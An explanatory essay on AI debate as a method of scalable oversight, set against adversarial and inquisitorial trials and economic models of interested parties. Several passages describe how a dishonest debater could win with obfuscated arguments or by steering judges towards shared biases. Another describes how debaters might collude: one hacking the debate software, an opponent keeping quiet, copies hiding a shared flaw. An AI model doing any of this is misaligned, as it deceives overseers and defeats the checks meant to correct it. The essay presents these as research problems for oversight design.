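# Adversarial legal procedure, AI debate and the design of mandated AI oversight

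## What trials and AI debates share, and where the comparison comes from

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work humans cannot fully check. Two AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and each is rewarded only for winning. Trials in England, the United States and many other countries are broadly similar. Opposing parties present evidence and arguments, and a judge or jury with no special knowledge of the subject chooses between them.

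Trials and AI debates both deal with situations where someone has to approve or reject work they cannot check alone. A juror in a medical negligence case, who has not studied surgery and has no time to learn it, must decide whether a surgeon operated competently. An official who reads a company's argument that its new AI system is safe may be no better able to judge it. Such people depend on others who know more and who often have a stake in the answer.

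The gap in knowledge can widen as AI systems improve. Developers train models partly on ratings of their output, and a rater who cannot tell a correct answer from one that is plausible but wrong will reward both. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that completes a research project in the quantitative social sciences, which even an expert would find very difficult to judge directly. Researchers call the difficulty of supervising such work the problem of scalable oversight. Several proposed solutions use AI systems to help the human supervisor, and debate does so by having two of them argue against each other.

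### Adversarial and inquisitorial procedure

In adversarial procedure, the opposing parties gather and present the evidence, and a largely passive judge or jury decides. It is the usual form of trial in countries whose law descends from England's. A civil case is between a claimant and a defendant, and a criminal case is between the prosecution, acting for the state, and the accused. Each party's advocates choose which witnesses to call and which arguments to press, and they cross-examine the other side's witnesses to expose errors, gaps or bias. Advocates may not knowingly present false evidence but, apart from prosecutors, who have wider duties, they have no general obligation to help the opponent's case.

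Most witnesses describe what they saw or heard. Expert witnesses may also give opinions, for instance on a cause of death or the safety of a machine. Each party usually picks and pays its own experts, so a jury may hear two qualified people contradict each other on a matter that no juror has studied. The judge decides what evidence the jury may hear and explains the law, and the jury decides what happened, normally without giving reasons. In the many trials without a jury, the judge does both jobs. If the evidence leaves the question open, the party with the burden of proof loses.

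In inquisitorial procedure, common in continental Europe, the judge is responsible for directing the investigation and questioning the witnesses. In the most serious French criminal cases, an investigating judge assembles a file of evidence for and against the accused before the trial, and the presiding judge leads the questioning at trial. In German civil cases, the court normally appoints the expert, rather than leaving the choice to the parties. Lawyers still propose lines of inquiry, ask further questions and argue about what the evidence proves. Real systems mix the two forms. An English judge, for example, may also question a witness.

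Adversarial procedure relies largely on an opponent who gains by finding the weak point in a case, and so does AI debate. Inquisitorial procedure gives that job to an official who should have no stake in the result. Much government review of technical products resembles the inquisitorial form, since an official reads the applicant's file and asks questions.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the game while working at the AI company OpenAI. In its simplest version two AI systems, which they call agents, compete over a single question:

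1. Both agents see a question, *q*.
2. Each agent states an answer, *a*₀ or *a*₁. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, *s*₀, *s*₁ and so on, up to a limit.
4. The judge sees the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss, so each agent maximises its own probability of winning.

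Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to choose the agent who "said the most useful true thing" as the winner. During training, the verdict serves as the reward. Both agents can be copies of one model, which then learns by competing against itself (self-play). Judging every debate would take people too much time, so Irving and colleagues would train another model to predict human verdicts and let it judge most debates.

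Once training ends, the developer can stop the game at the second step and use the answer as it stands. Debate is less like a trial here than the shared vocabulary suggests, because a training debate matters mainly for how the model will behave afterwards, while a trial exists to decide the case at hand. A full debate on a live question is also possible. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described a person judging a few debates on an important question to learn the reasons for an answer as well as the answer.

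The paper's running example is a debate about where to go on vacation. One agent, Alice, answers "Alaska", and the other, Bob, answers "Bali". The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent resigns because it does not expect another statement to change the judge's mind.

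The stopping rule matters because the judge's certainty is a poor guide to when the debate should end. The judge might have been sure of Bali after Bob's first answer, having forgotten about the passport, and then sure of Alaska after Alice's reply, not knowing about the expedited service. The agents also follow one line of argument to its end rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches and the temperatures. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to her original claim. Irving later called the example overly simple, after a reader asked why Alice would raise the passport if she knew that Bob had a strong reply.

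The authors' central claim, on which the whole proposal depends, is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, they hope play will settle into an equilibrium in which both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can. In an equilibrium, neither agent can do better by changing its strategy alone. They also hope that self-play can find such an equilibrium, and that the resulting agents will be about as capable as agents trained without any safety measures.

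OpenAI's announcement of the same title, *AI safety via debate* (2018), uses an example to illustrate why lying might be hard. Two people see a photograph that is hidden from the judge. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat, and that a certain small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to claim that it shows a dog, says that the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to keep adding lies to make his earlier ones fit the surrounding facts, and eventually Alice can show the judge a pixel on which the two disagree. OpenAI staff played this game informally and found that the honest player tended to win.

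That is weak evidence for a claim about complex questions, and Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Irving later described a setting where it failed, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2026. In experiments where people debated physics problems, debaters sometimes won with an obfuscated argument, which is wrong somewhere but so large that neither side can find the flaw. Irving also said that AI models could sustain only a couple of turns of adversarial argument before their accuracy declined, whereas people can manage dozens.

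### Where the idea came from

Writers who explain AI debate often compare it to a trial. BlueDot Impact's *Can we make AI systems safer by having them debate each other?* gives the example of jurors, who decide on guilt after hearing prosecution and defence even though they are not experts in law or forensics. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) says the set-up "mirrors the adversarial dynamics of a judicial process". *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from much the same group, opens with a trial lawyers' maxim about jury selection. These comparisons could easily give the impression that the inventors of AI debate modelled it on the trial.

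Irving and colleagues, however, write that they found debate while trying to understand amplification, an earlier proposal by Christiano and others. In amplification, a person who cannot answer a question breaks it into easier subquestions, an AI system answers those, and the person combines those answers into an answer to the original question. The developer then trains the system on the result, so that it can help with harder questions.

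Irving told the Future of Life Institute that one of his two worries about amplification was that the person has to think of the right subquestions. Suppose several well-meaning people use amplification to assess a job applicant, and the applicant's name subtly biases them at every step. If nobody thinks to ask whether the name is affecting the decision, the bias goes uncorrected. An opposing agent with a reason to look for flaws might point it out.

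The other worry was efficiency, and the idea for addressing it came from AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that played the board game Go very well. Irving had been imagining one module to explain an AI system's answers, a second to explain the explanations, and so on with no clear end. After AlphaGo, Irving saw that if the first module looked for flaws in the answer, and the second for flaws in the first module's criticisms, the series became a zero-sum game, a type of problem that machine learning had just been shown to handle well. Go also provided an example of a weak judge. A novice cannot tell whether a master's move is good, but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score. The proposal also drew on complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, for a formal argument that a limited judge can settle far harder questions by watching ideal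 opponents than by working alone.

The idea predates the paper. In a thread about it on the forum LessWrong, also titled *AI Safety via Debate*, a co-author recalled arguing for debates in 2015. The reason given is again about amplification: an error buried deep among the subquestions might never come up in training, but a debater who stood to gain from it could steer the discussion there.

OpenAI introduced law as an analogy. Its announcement compares the exchange, in a parenthesis, to "expert witnesses arguing to convince a jury". The paper has a short paragraph on the analogy, which notes that legal arguments include experts who explain details to judges or juries with no knowledge of the field, and that a better understanding of when such arguments reach the truth would inform the design of AI debates. The paper does not pursue the point and cites no legal scholarship. Its source on competitive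 debating is an episode of the radio programme *Radiolab*. Irving did not regard courts as a finished model either, and remarked in the LessWrong thread that lawyers write the rules for legal debates, one reason to think that AI researchers could design better ones. *Writeup*, a follow-up by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI in late 2019, credits a conversation with inspiring their "cross-examination idea", so at least the courtroom's vocabulary had some influence.

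A debating agent is only partly comparable to an expert witness, because it is also an advocate. Like an expert, it knows the subject better than the judge does. But an expert in court mostly answers advocates' questions, while a debating agent chooses its own line of argument and wins or loses by the verdict, as an advocate does.

Irving's group tried something close to this with people. Two debaters who knew quantum computing argued a question about it before a judge who had some general background but didn't know the field. Irving, who argued the honest side, described how an honest debater can press an opponent for a specific algorithm and then for its details, until the dispute reaches something the judge can look up. In this debate, however, the judge misunderstood how Irving had framed the question. The judge said little and nobody noticed the misunderstanding, which made the honest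 case harder to win. Irving concluded that judges may need to take a more active part. The lesson comes from one informal session, but it bears directly on the passive role that adversarial procedure gives the judge.

### Differences from a trial

The clearest difference the 2018 paper draws between its game and legal argument is that both agents may choose what to defend, and they may defend the same answer. A defence lawyer cannot change sides even if the prosecution's case is convincing. Parties to a lawsuit can settle, and an accused person can plead guilty, but they may do so because of cost or risk and not because they agree about the facts. Irving and colleagues let the agents choose so that neither is rewarded specifically for fooling the judge, and they hope that both will end up telling the truth.

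A reader on LessWrong asked what a debate would look like if both agents gave the same answer. Irving replied that once both agents give the same true answer, the rest of the game does not matter. He left open whether agents might be drawn to a shared answer that is slightly wrong. For a related reason, Irving and his co-authors reject rewarding both agents when both seem honest, because the agents could then collude on consistent lies. The game therefore stays zero-sum even when the answers match.

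An agent may also argue that nobody can answer the question with confidence, and the judge should reward the agent if it succeeds. But a court usually has to reach a decision, and it uses the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive.

In AI debate, unlike in a trial, an agent can win by exposing a flaw in just one of its opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several. Irving and colleagues draw this contrast with competitive debating, where speakers lose credit for every argument they leave unanswered. In a trial, a jury may decide that a witness was wrong about the time and still believe the rest of the testimony. Letting one flaw decide the debate keeps it short, because the agents can go straight to the most contested point. It works less well for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence, as legal verdicts often do. Irving and colleagues suggest that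 agents state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the agent who made it overstated that confidence.

A reader on LessWrong found a problem with that remedy. An honest agent with limited time will overstate some points and understate others, and the opponent can pick the worst overstatement and attack only that. A co-author was fairly optimistic that some mechanism could fix this, but had not worked one out. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a later research plan from Anthropic and New York University that dropped the rule. In that plan, the judge weighs the entire argument and does not have to focus on a single crux, and a debate may end undecided if neither side makes a complete case. The researchers expected this to make debate less brittle, but also expected that some questions would take an extreme amount of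 work to resolve and that others might be impossible to resolve.

Finally, Irving and colleagues make the agents equally strong by giving both the same underlying model. If Alice were much stronger than Bob, she might tell lies that he could not refute. In a trial, one side may have far more money or a far better advocate. Courts also cannot inspect a witness's thoughts, whereas Irving and colleagues consider letting each agent read the other's internal computations from earlier turns, which would make intentional lies easy to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

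Even when one model argues both sides, it may argue one better than the other, as a co-author pointed out on LessWrong. The co-author also doubted that matched strength was a large advantage. Carro and colleagues later found evidence of such an imbalance on moral and other contested questions, where models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already favoured.

### Experiments that assign the sides

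In practice, AI debaters can rarely choose which side to argue, beginning with the 2018 paper's own experiment. Two agents saw an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge, a simple image classifier, saw only the few pixels they revealed. The researchers assigned one agent to be honest and the other to lie. They reasoned that if the honest agent can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and an agent trained to play well would become honest. When the judge saw six pixels, its accuracy was 59.4% if they were chosen at random and 88.9% if the debaters chose them.

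Most later researchers kept assigning answers to the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, note that previous work had done this, and they introduce a variant called open debate, where one debater defends the answer the model itself would have given. The opponent must still take the other side, so the two can never agree. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, treat fixed positions as part of the definition of standard debate and propose an alternative in which the systems may change their answers.

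Experimenters have good practical reasons for assigning sides. To measure a judge's accuracy, they need a question with a known answer and a debater to defend the wrong one. Current models may also be reluctant to disagree. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues gave one debater a true statement and the other a false one, and required each to keep to a consistent line of reasoning. They feared that models trained to be truthful would otherwise converge on a shared position. Two truthful agents reaching the same answer would have been a success in the game as Irving and colleagues first described it.

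The experiments resemble a trial more than the original 2018 proposal did, because each debater is assigned a side. The debater with the false answer can win only if the judge makes a mistake, much like an advocate whose client is in the wrong. Research on how jurors handle skilled argument for a false claim is therefore more directly relevant to the experiments than to the proposal. The experiments can show whether a judge tends to side with the honest debater, but they do not test the hope that two debaters free to choose their answers would both choose the true one.

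## Why a contest between interested parties might reveal the truth

Computer scientists and economists have worked out conditions under which a poorly informed judge can learn the truth from two opponents who care only about winning. Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to ask how hard a question a limited judge could settle if the debaters played perfectly. Economists have asked since the 1980s what a court, a buyer or a voter can learn from people with a stake in the outcome. Both groups obtained strong results, but their assumptions hold only partly in real debates.

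### One line of argument instead of all of them

The full case for an answer to a hard question is usually too long for anyone to hear. Each point can have several objections, and each objection several replies, so the possible arguments branch like a tree. A debate follows only one path through this tree, but that path can still be good evidence about the whole tree because two strong opponents chose it.

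Suppose Alice's answer is right and she has a good reply to every objection. Then Bob loses no matter which objection he raises. If her answer is wrong, at least one objection has no good reply, and Bob will raise it if he is skilled. So a judge who sees Bob's best objection fail can infer that his weaker ones would have failed too. But if Bob is unskilled or careless, the judge learns little from Alice's win.

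Complexity theory makes this precise. Theorists call a method feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with such a method, *H*, which reads a question *q* and any statements about it and answers yes or no. What *H* can settle depends on how much help it gets:

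- Alone, *H*(*q*) settles the problems in the class P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.
- With one adviser, who supplies a statement *x*, it settles the class NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. The answer is yes if some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) say yes.
- With two opponents who make one statement each, the answer is yes if Alice has some *x* that survives every reply *y* from Bob.
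- If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question, it settles the class PSPACE. This contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is far larger than P or NP, though nobody has proved that it is larger at all. PSPACE includes playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of moves, and simulating a physical system over an exponentially long time. In theory, a judge who could never solve such a problem, or even check a solution, can still pick the right side by watching perfect opponents debate.

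### Finding a false count by halving

Irving and colleagues illustrate the result with the problem of counting the primes in a large range. A computer can quickly test whether one number is prime, but the range contains too many numbers to test one at a time.

For example, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must divide her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob must name a half where her count is false. They then repeat this with that half.

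| Split | Alice's counts | True counts | Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 3 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 4 | 1 at 15, 0 at 16 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's counts add up at each split and then tests a single number. Since 15 is 3 times 5, Alice loses. She could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but her two counts had to add up to seven, so at least one would still have been false. If she had claimed six and divided it correctly, Bob could not have named a false half. Doubling the range adds only one split, so a range of a million numbers takes about 20 splits.

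Bob needs to know the true count in each half. The theorem ensures that he can by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power and only the judge is limited. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect trained systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

The method also works well here because the judge only has to add the two halves together. Irving and colleagues are unsure whether it would work for questions where the judge must weigh different kinds of evidence. They also describe a case where it fails, in which Alice reports a simulation that involves chance. She can choose outcomes that are each plausible but together extremely improbable, which leaves Bob no false step to name.

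### The handwritten-digit experiment

The experiment with handwritten digits was a first test of the idea. In the version where the judge saw four pixels instead of six, its accuracy was 48.2% with random pixels and 85.2% with pixels that the debaters chose. The standard was strict, because the researchers tried all nine false digits for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them fooled the judge.

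Those results depended on a rule requiring the liar to name a digit before revealing any pixels. Without the rule, the liar won whenever the judge guessed any wrong digit, and accuracy fell from 88.9% to 74.4% with six pixels and from 85.2% to 59.7% with four. Civil courts have a comparable rule, since the parties normally set out their claims in writing before the trial.

The experiment is only an illustration of debate. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about them, and they used no language. A search program, rather than a trained system, picked each pixel after testing thousands of continuations on the judge itself, which no debater could do with a human judge. And because the comparison was with random pixels, the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from having an opponent and how much from informed help. An honest helper working alone might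 also have raised the judge's accuracy.

The liar's successes were mostly of one kind, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because debaters were allowed to reveal only pixels with ink in them. An honest debater therefore could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had a line.

### Economic models of interested parties

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated judge may not need a contest if the parties can hide facts but cannot fake them. Suppose sellers can prove how good their products are. A buyer who knows this will take silence as a bad sign, so sellers of the best goods offer proof. The buyer then knows that any silent seller has something less than the best, so sellers of the next-best goods offer proof too, and so on until only sellers of the worst goods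 stay silent.

A naive buyer does not reason this way, and adding more sellers may not help if they all want to hide the same fact. Opposed interests can help. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, all the facts are disclosed if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. In a lawsuit over money, a fact that hurts one side usually helps the other, so someone has a reason to produce it.

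Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared this kind of contest with an arbitrator who investigates alone. The contest did better, even though the lone arbitrator was on average as well informed as the two parties. This was because the burden of proof in a contest let the arbitrator learn something even when neither side proved its case.

Suppose a company says that a machine is safe, a critic says that it is not, and at the outset each is equally likely to be right. If the machine is safe, the company has a 90% chance of holding proof. If it is unsafe, the critic has only a 30% chance. When neither side offers proof, the machine is probably unsafe, because this happens with 70% of unsafe machines and only 10% of safe ones. If the company must prove its case or lose, the arbitrator is wrong only about the 10% of safe machines that the company can't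 prove safe, or 5% of all cases. An arbitrator who investigates alone and finds the truth 60% of the time, the average of the two parties' chances, has to guess in the other 40% of cases and gets half of those wrong, or 20% of all cases.

The working-paper version, *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1997), adds that improving a party's information brings increasing returns, while improving the arbitrator's does not.

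In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explained why two partisans may search harder for evidence than one neutral investigator. Suppose an agency can base pay only on its final decision, and equally strong evidence on both sides would leave things as they are. An investigator who finds evidence on both sides then earns no more than one who finds nothing. If each search succeeds 40% of the time, searching one side has a 40% chance of changing the decision, and searching both raises that only to 48%. The investigator has little reason to do the second search, and a reason to hide any evidence from it that would offset the first. Two advocates, each paid only if their own side wins, have to search to earn anything.

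The agency can therefore get both searches done for less money, although each advocate will want to hide unfavourable evidence. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the model, lets the agency pay for the information itself as well as for the decision, and finds that partisans still cost less to hire than impartial agents. Researchers have also compared the two procedures in laboratory experiments.

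In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, Emons and Fluet (2009) model a dispute in which the parties can distort evidence. Each side pays a fixed cost to testify, plus an amount that rises with the size of the distortion, as when an expert charges more to exaggerate more. Both sides know how much the defendant owes, while the arbiter knows only the average amount owed in such cases and how the costs of testifying are calculated.

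Suppose the average is 10 and the fixed cost is 2. If the true amount is between 8 and 12, testifying is not worth the money, so both sides stay silent and the arbiter awards 10. If it is above 12, only the plaintiff testifies. The plaintiff exaggerates, which costs money, but the arbiter expects this and corrects for it. If the plaintiff claims 14, the arbiter works out that the true amount is 14 − 1 + e⁻², or about 13.14, and awards that.

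Emons and Fluet found that an arbiter who decides whom to hear does better than a contest when accuracy matters either very little or a great deal. When it matters very little, the arbiter can save money by hearing nobody. The contest can do better between these extremes, because the parties spend money only on unusual cases.

This model works because parties have more reason to avoid bigger lies. An AI system can write a false paragraph about as easily as a true one, so in AI debate the deterrent to lying has to come mainly from an opponent who can expose the lie.

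Other economists have been less favourable to contests. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compared a judge who sees the most favourable evidence from each party with a neutral investigator who averages a sample, and found that neither was better in every case. Jesse Shapiro modelled special interests competing to influence voters, and found that their competition could leave voters knowing less, especially where the economic stakes were high and scientists were likely to agree. Shapiro offers this as an explanation for persistent public ignorance about climate change.

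### What the two theories assume

The computer scientists and the economists make four similar assumptions:

| Assumption | Theory of AI debate | Economic models |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable facts | The dispute ends at a step the judge can check | Parties cannot fake evidence, or pay more for bigger distortions |
| Matched opponents | Both debaters play perfectly | Each side has evidence, or will search for it if paid by result |
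| No collusion | One side's gain is the other's loss | The parties' interests conflict |
| Reliable judge | The judge makes no mistakes on simple steps | In most models, the judge understands the parties' motives |

A debate needs facts that can be checked. Irving and colleagues note that two agents cannot usefully debate a coin flip if nobody ever reveals the coin. But the judge may not need to understand every term. In one of their examples, Alice says the first mistake in a proof of several thousand pages is on page 1729, and the debate narrows to one small inference in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The judge may still be able to see that the conclusion follows from statements both sides accept. Alice cannot then switch to a different complaint, because she said this was the first mistake. Irving and colleagues expected the example to make readers uneasy, and they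 did not know whether people could judge such steps reliably. A debate about how an AI system will behave after release may not narrow to a step the judge can assess, because there may be nothing yet to check.

Opponents in court are often badly matched. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost than inquisitorial procedure. They also found that the parties' wealth limits how much they investigate, so inquisitorial procedure, in which the state controls the spending, may still be better overall. Using two copies of one AI model largely removes the mismatch, but the copies are likely to share blind spots, and neither will expose a mistake that both make.

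Because the game is zero-sum, debaters should have no incentive to collude. Irving and colleagues note that this remains true over many debates, so a debater gains nothing by going easy on its opponent in one debate in return for a favour in a later one.

The protection lasts only as long as the game stays zero-sum. Irving and colleagues consider a debater capable enough to break into the software that runs the debate and make both sides win forever. The opponent could win the current debate by reporting the attempt, but would gain more by keeping quiet if the attack worked. Two copies of a model might also share a goal that matters more to them than winning, such as hiding a flaw they both have, and the scoring would not remove that goal. Two manufacturers whose products share a defect would have a similar reason to keep quiet about it in court.

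### Obfuscated arguments

Bob could name the false half in the prime-counting game because he knew the true counts. When a debater lacks such knowledge, a dishonest opponent may be able to use an obfuscated argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in their physics debates a dishonest debater could often construct one even when both sides knew that its conclusion was wrong.

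They use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers, to explain the problem. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody is known to have found its factors. Suppose Alice argues that it is prime. She picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if he could reliably say which, he could find the factors. Splitting the ranges further does not help, because almost every small range contains no factor, so the judge could check one step after another and find nothing wrong.

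Alice can make the same complaint about Bob's honest proof that the test works, saying it must contain a mistake although she does not know where. The judge then has two long arguments, and each side says the other's is flawed but cannot point to a flaw.

Barnes and Christiano did not think that this trick would defeat a debate, because Bob could explain that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves little. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. The dishonest debater built each one from many supporting claims that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and had about an even chance of being true otherwise. The claims sounded reasonable, but enough of them were false to support the wrong answer. Honest arguments could be just as unwieldy. Two of them had around 30 statements each when less than half of the argument had been written out, and the judge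 often had to be at least 99% sure of a single statement for the honest side to win.

They concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if the debaters could find a flaw by searching at random, or if the conclusion would still hold despite a few mistakes. If the debaters are also limited to polynomial time, debate can settle only the questions in a class called MA, rather than all of PSPACE. MA is roughly the set of questions with a proof short enough to write out in full and check with the help of random sampling.

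This excludes much of what experts know. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are often justifiably 90% confident based on experience, but could not break their reasons into steps that a layperson could check in a reasonable time.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way round the problem. Bob only has to estimate how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, rather than find the flaw, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

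1. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into a few smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them.
3. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that claim.
5. In the last round, a human judges one simple claim. Alice gains if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she said, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.

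There are also smaller payments in earlier rounds, which give Bob a reason to keep his estimates consistent with each other.

Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which one. Bob can say that each claim is 90% likely to be true, but that they cannot all be true. If Alice picks one and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. Bob can still call her overall conclusion false.

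Brown-Cohen and his co-authors proved that Bob can do this against any dishonest Alice with not much more computing power than she has, if each round has only a few claims. Their upper limit on the computation he needs grows more than eightfold with each extra claim, so it is very high even for ten claims.

But an honest Alice can lose too. If her conclusion depends on many claims all being true, Bob can defeat it by expressing a little doubt about each. The proof therefore requires her argument to be stable, meaning that if each claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a small number.

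Brown-Cohen and his co-authors give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4. A chain of 100 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 100, so a 1% doubt about each step can be enough to undermine the whole chain.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect legal and scientific arguments that combine many uncertain pieces of evidence to be stable. The 2018 one-flaw rule suited such arguments badly. If an honest prover cannot find any stable argument for a true conclusion, the protocol rejects the conclusion, which they regard as erring on the side of safety. Three of the co-authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper.

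An honest Alice's guaranteed reward may also be very small. The proof shows that she receives at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where *d* is the depth of the argument. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, this minimum is 1/4096, which could be hard to detect in training.

### How many human judgments a debate needs

Even if the debaters can find the flaws, a person must have time to judge them. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of a debate the judge needs to read, measured in bits, each the answer to one yes-or-no question.

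Cross-examination here is narrower than a lawyer's questioning of a witness. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose and checks it against the two earlier values it depends on. For a calculation of *s* steps, the judge has to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, which is about 23 bits for a million steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that, for any problem debate can feasibly decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows no faster than the logarithm of the question's length. They put the number at around 20 bits for a question a million bits long. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least that many.

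This saves time for the judge but not for the debaters, since Alice may have to write out a million steps and Bob has to find the wrong one. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and whether it would hold for limited ones is an open question. Another open question is how to measure the work involved when the judge must make a judgment, such as whether an action is harmful, instead of reading a bit.

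The judge may also get a step wrong. The prover-estimator paper and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* treat human judgment as an oracle, a source that the debaters and the judge's procedure can consult and whose answers count as correct. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, dropped that assumption for a person questioning a single AI system. More checks make it harder for a false claim to get through, but each also gives the person another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If the AI system always answers adequately and the person performs each check correctly 99% of the time, their formula guarantees only about an 82% chance that a true claim will survive 20 checks.

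Consistent errors are more dangerous than random ones in a debate, because a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards them. Irving and colleagues were particularly concerned about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. They suggested a majority vote among several judges. This would reduce random mistakes but not correct an error that most judges share, and experiments have found that judges err systematically.

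## Whether the parties or the judge should gather the evidence

Lawyers argued about whether the parties or the judge should gather and present the evidence long before economists modelled legal contests. Regulators face much the same choice with an AI system, since their officials can either investigate it themselves or rely on what the developer and a critic bring them.

### Arguments for each procedure

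The best-known argument for leaving the evidence to the parties comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. A judge who directs an investigation needs an early theory of the case to decide what to ask next. Once a familiar pattern seems to emerge, the judge tends to accept evidence that fits it and overlook evidence that does not. Fuller called this the tendency to "judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar". An adversarial hearing guards against it because each party keeps its own account of the facts in front of the judge until the end. Markus, in *A Theory of Trial Advocacy*, adds that once a tribunal comes to prefer one conclusion, it starts to choose and interpret evidence as an advocate would.

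Damaška (1975), in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, explains why this is hard to avoid. Continental judges typically receive a file before the trial that summarises what each witness knows. They need it to ask useful questions, but it leads them to form expectations before they have heard anyone. Judges usually know about this danger, which reduces it but does not remove it. English and American judges, by contrast, may question a witness but often know too little about the case to ask anything useful.

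Damaška also described drawbacks of party control that its defenders seldom mention, and that arise even when every lawyer behaves ethically. A fact that neither party wants to raise may never reach the judge, because witnesses answer narrow questions, whereas in continental Europe they first tell their own story. Lawyers who prepare witnesses can alter their memories, because a witness may fill a gap with whatever the lawyer seems to expect and later remember having seen it. Cross-examination can make reliable testimony look doubtful. A juror who needs the answer to a particular question usually has no way to ask it.

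Marvin Frankel, an American federal judge, complained more broadly in *The Search for Truth* (1975) that an advocate's job was to win, and that the profession imposed no comparable duty to help the court find the truth. He wanted lawyers to disclose important facts even when these hurt their clients. Damaška quotes Frankel's description of cross-examination as "equally lethal for heroes and villains".

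John Langbein argued for the German approach in *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985). A German civil judge decides which witnesses to hear and in what order, and can start with the issue most likely to settle the dispute. The parties' lawyers still take part, but they have little contact with witnesses beforehand and so little chance to coach them. Langbein thought this kept much of the benefit of opposing lawyers without relying on partisans to gather the facts.

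Adding a procedure from one system to the other can be difficult. Germany's code of criminal procedure has allowed the parties to cross-examine witnesses since 1877, but Damaška reported that nobody did so. In the 1960s a Croatian court tried letting the parties question witnesses, after its chief justice returned from America impressed by cross-examination. The court prepared poorly, and Damaška calls the attempt a fiasco.

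Damaška also warned that "truth" can mean different things in a trial. In a reckless driving case, evidence can establish the car's speed. Whether the driver took enough care also depends on a legal standard, and an answer can be right or wrong only relative to that standard. Whether an AI system is safe enough to release likewise depends partly on a standard, so better fact-finding alone would not settle it.

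### Testing whether a contest corrects bias

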